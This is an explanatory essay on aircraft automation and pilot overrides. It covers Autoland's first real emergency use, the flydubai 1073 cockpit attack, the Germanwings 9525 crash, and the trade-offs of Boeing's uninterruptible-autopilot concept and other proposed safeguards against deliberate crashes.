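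A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. It can also start by itself, but it cannot directly measure whether the pilot is awake, so it relies on a lack of response. The triggers vary between aircraft. Typically, if the pilot has touched nothing for a long time at high altitude, the display shows a prompt. If the pilot does not answer, the autopilot descends to thicker air, where someone short of oxygen may recover. If there is still no response, Autoland takes over. A loss of cabin pressure can also set off the sequence.

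The system then does the following:

1. It chooses an airport, taking into account the distance, fuel, runway length, wind and weather.
2. It plans a route that avoids terrain and storms.
3. It broadcasts a spoken emergency message to air traffic control and shows instructions to the passengers.
4. It descends, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine.

The pilot can cancel Autoland with one press of the autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel. Like Auto GCAS, Autoland takes full control of the aircraft but is easy to override. If it activates when the pilot is not incapacitated, the mistake is fairly harmless because the pilot can take back control.

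### A conscious crew that left it on

Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air, a twin-turboprop aircraft, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the low cabin pressure triggered Autoland. An automated voice told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed.

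Both pilots were conscious, and their company, Buffalo River Aviation, said afterwards that they had chosen to leave the system on. They were in cloud over mountains, in icing conditions, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also cited the system's all-or-nothing design. The pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

Most of these reasons suggest that the pilots' trust was sensible. They had several problems to handle, and the system was flying well. No crew had relied on it in an emergency before, so the pilots had no service record to judge it by. They did not need to trust it completely, because they could watch it and cancel it, though they would have had less time to correct a mistake close to the runway.

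Autoland's all-or-nothing design gave the pilots a different kind of reason not to cancel it. They could not, for example, choose the airport themselves and leave the flying to the system. Cancelling would have given them the whole workload at once, in cloud and ice. Their decision therefore shows that they preferred Autoland to flying by hand at that moment, which is weaker evidence of trust than it first appears. The explanation for their decision also comes from their employer, and one successful landing is little evidence of how often the system would succeed.

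The King Air pilots were able to fly, so the activation was technically unnecessary, but it did them little harm because they only wanted to land safely. F-16 pilots, by contrast, objected to early interventions because these could ruin an attack.

### The attack on flydubai 1073

On 30 September 2026, a fight broke out in the cockpit of flydubai flight 1073, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 carrying 174 passengers from Dubai to Tel Aviv. Saudi Arabia's interior ministry said the next day that its preliminary investigation had found that the co-pilot assaulted the captain. On 3 October the UAE's attorney-general added that the co-pilot had used the cockpit's emergency axe and tried to take control of the aircraft. Khaleej Times' *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 ‘terrorist act’ continues* (2026) reports both statements.

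The aircraft dived during the struggle. The tracking service Flightradar24 recorded a loss of more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds, while Payne and Plucinska (2026), in *Airline chiefs say can’t fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*, give 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. Even the lower figure is an average of more than 28,000 feet per minute, which at a typical cruising speed requires a descent angle well over 30 degrees.

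Geo News' *flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Tel Aviv airport* (2026) reports that the attorney-general made more serious allegations on 9 October. He said the co-pilot had planned to crash into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport and had confessed, in his lawyer's presence, to planning and carrying out the attack alone. Prosecutors were still checking this account and looking for accomplices. The UAE had announced no formal charges by 8 October. The airline's recruitment checks had found no sign of extremist views.

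Accounts of the rescue differ. Payne and Plucinska report that the injured captain opened the cockpit door, that passengers overpowered the co-pilot, and that one of them helped to stabilise the aircraft. JNS's *Boeing explains its silence, as ‘false flag’ claims swirl around flydubai attack* mentions a passenger, a plumber, who said he pulled back on the control column. According to the attorney-general, a captain travelling on board for the return flight saw the cockpit door opening and closing, entered with the access code, and regained control with his own co-pilot. These accounts may describe different moments of the same rescue. The two off-duty pilots landed the aircraft at Tabuk, in Saudi Arabia.

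It is also unclear how the dive began. In Globes' *מי יכול לפתוח את דלת הקוקפיט, וכיצד מפעילים את אות החירום?*, a former El Al captain suggests that someone hit or pushed the control column during the fight and that this disconnected the autopilot, as designed. A dive over Saudi Arabia would not have helped a plan to reach Tel Aviv, so it may have been accidental or a change of plan. Saudi Arabia has opened an air accident investigation alongside the UAE's criminal one, according to *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia launches air safety probe into flydubai incident, sources say* (Lampert, Hepher and colleagues, 2026).

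The 737 MAX's largely mechanical controls have no hard limits on pitch. An Airbus in normal law would have stopped the nose at 15 degrees down, and its overspeed protection would have started to raise it. At about 450 knots, an aircraft descending at 15 degrees loses roughly 6,000 feet in half a minute, less than half of what flydubai 1073 lost. Hard limits could therefore have given the rescuers more time. But the 737's design also helped them, because the aircraft responded to whoever was holding the column.

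### A descent inside every limit

Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320, had all the protections of normal law. On 24 March 2015, after the captain went to the toilet, the co-pilot locked the cockpit door and deliberately crashed the aircraft in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The BEA established that he did this largely through the autopilot, by selecting a target altitude of 100 feet while the aircraft was cruising at 38,000 feet.

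The aircraft lost about 33,000 feet in ten minutes, or 3,300 feet per minute. At its speed, that is a slope of about 4 degrees, not much steeper than the usual 3-degree landing approach. The envelope protection had nothing to correct because the wing was far from stalling, the load factor was close to 1 g, and the speed stayed within the permitted maximum.

The quantities that the protection limits do not depend on where the ground is. A 4-degree descent is as safe for the wing in front of a mountain as it is over the sea. An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's path with the ground, but it can only warn, and a pilot who wants to crash will ignore it.

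Automatic terrain avoidance, as on the F-16, would be more relevant, but it would have to let the aircraft land. The F-16's system does not act during landing. If an airliner's system were also inactive near runways, it would not protect a passenger terminal close to them, where the flydubai co-pilot allegedly planned to crash.

Designers could close part of the gap by allowing low flight only when the aircraft is lined up with a runway. But the captain of US Airways 1549 saved everyone aboard by landing on a river after the engines lost thrust. A system that blocked descent away from a runway could have raised the nose, used up the aircraft's remaining speed and made the landing far worse.

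### How large the threat is

*Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul* (Arvinte, 2026) relays, in Romanian, a Wall Street Journal report that at least 800 people have died since 2005 in crashes that US officials suspect, or have confirmed, pilots caused on purpose. Total deaths in commercial aviation fell by 35% between 2005 and 2025 while flights increased by 37%, so deliberate crashes may account for a growing share of deaths.

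The figure of 800 is uncertain, however. More than 600 of those people died on Malaysia Airlines 370 in 2014, a China Eastern flight in 2022 and an Air India flight in 2025, and the local investigators have not concluded that a pilot caused any of the three. An Indian pilots' group disputes the theory that a pilot caused the Air India crash. FlightGlobal notes that the NTSB blamed deliberate acts for the earlier losses of an Egyptian Boeing 767 and a SilkAir 737, but the Egyptian and Indonesian authorities disagreed.

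The uncertainty also affects how a filter should be designed. India's preliminary report on the Air India crash says both engines' fuel switches moved to cut-off just after take-off, but does not establish why. A filter that supervised only the flight controls could not keep an aircraft flying without fuel. A system meant to stop every deliberate crash would also have to restrict how pilots shut down engines, which they need to do quickly in a fire.

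### The uninterruptible autopilot

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush promised to look for technology that would let controllers take over an aircraft in distress and land it remotely. Boeing and Honeywell studied systems that could overrule pilots. Don Bateman, a Honeywell engineer, believed that aircraft should reject commands that would destroy them.

Boeing patented its version in 2006. It would engage when the security of the cockpit controls was in danger, and could be activated automatically, by someone on board, or by a signal from outside. It would then disconnect the cockpit controls, and nobody on board could cut its power. Its commands could come from the ground or from instructions stored on the aircraft. Mint describes an encrypted satellite link to a certified pilot on the ground. Boeing says it never installed the system on its commercial aircraft.

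The design works against a hijacker who breaks in from the cabin, because the pilots can activate it before they lose control. It works less well against a hostile pilot. The flydubai captain might have reached a switch after the first blow, but the Germanwings captain was locked out of the cockpit. A switch in the cabin would have helped him, but it would also have let anyone who reached it take control away from a healthy crew.

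Automatic detection is harder still. Autoland can infer incapacity from a lack of response, but a hostile pilot responds normally and gives valid commands. Most of the Germanwings descent would have looked ordinary to software with no information about the pilot's intentions. Air-Guardian, an MIT system mentioned in Mint, tracks where pilots are looking and detects when their attention differs from the machine's. It might identify a distracted pilot, but an attacker may be paying close attention.

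### The case against removing the override

The Lufthansa 1829 crew had to switch off part of the system to stop a protection that was acting on false data. A crew could not do this if an uninterruptible autopilot activated by mistake.

How serious this objection is depends on how often the system activates falsely and how often a false activation ends in a crash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot tries to crash on one flight in 100 million and that the system stops half of these attempts. It then prevents one crash in every 200 million flights. If one false activation in 100 ends in a crash, the system does more harm than good unless false activations occur on fewer than one flight in 2 million. If only one in 10,000 ends in a crash, the threshold is one flight in 20,000. Making the automatic landing extremely reliable could therefore answer the objection, even if the detector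 is imperfect. But one successful landing in Colorado, by a small aircraft with two pilots watching, is far too little evidence of that reliability.

Hacking is the other main technical objection and, according to the Wall Street Journal, one reason remote landing never reached passenger aircraft. If people on the ground can overrule a hostile pilot through a data link, an intruder could use the same link to overrule a good pilot, possibly on many aircraft at once. The best response is to omit the link. Autoland chooses an airport and lands without commands from the ground, and an uninterruptible version could in principle do the same. This would remove the easiest route for an attacker, but not the risk of a software fault or of tampering during maintenance.

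Somebody also has to decide when to take control from the pilots. The Emirati airline flydubai was carrying mostly Israeli passengers through Saudi airspace on flight 1073. All three governments could have claimed an interest in the decision, and none could see into the cockpit. Ground controllers would have had seconds to tell an attack from an emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure, when pilots also descend quickly and may be too busy to talk.

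Airline executives have been sceptical that any measure can remove the threat. Ryanair's Michael O'Leary said of a "mad person in a cockpit" that "it's very difficult to legislate for it". Lufthansa's Carsten Spohr said that there is no absolute safety and that mental health screening was already robust. The Germanwings case gives some support for improving treatment and reporting as well as technology. The co-pilot was apparently psychotic weeks before the crash and had been recommended for hospital treatment, but German privacy law kept his doctor from alerting the authorities. If the allegations about the flydubai co-pilot's motive are correct, such measures would have been less likely to identify him as a risk.

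### What Boeing is reportedly considering

Boeing executives have privately discussed deliberate crashes as a leading cause of death in commercial aviation, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, and the company has considered the risk while designing its next aircraft. Pilots would keep final say over how it flies, but its computers are expected to include new automatic safeguards that would make the plane harder to crash, whether by accident or on purpose. Boeing declined to discuss deliberate crashes with the newspaper.

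"Harder" could mean that an override takes time or effort. A delay would have been useful on flydubai 1073, where help arrived quickly, but less useful on Germanwings 9525, where the captain could not get through the door during a ten-minute descent. Another option is to let the crew cancel an automatic recovery only if both pilots agree. A lone attacker would then need the other pilot's agreement, and two honest pilots could still stop a false activation. However, a pilot whose colleague had collapsed would be unable to correct a faulty system.

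Requiring both pilots to agree would also conflict with Airbus's plans to let one pilot fly alone in cruise while the other rests. Mike Whitaker, a former FAA head, called a hostile pilot alone in the cockpit a huge risk and the reason the concept fails. Airbus says it supports a two-pilot cockpit and wants to use the technology to make flying safer.
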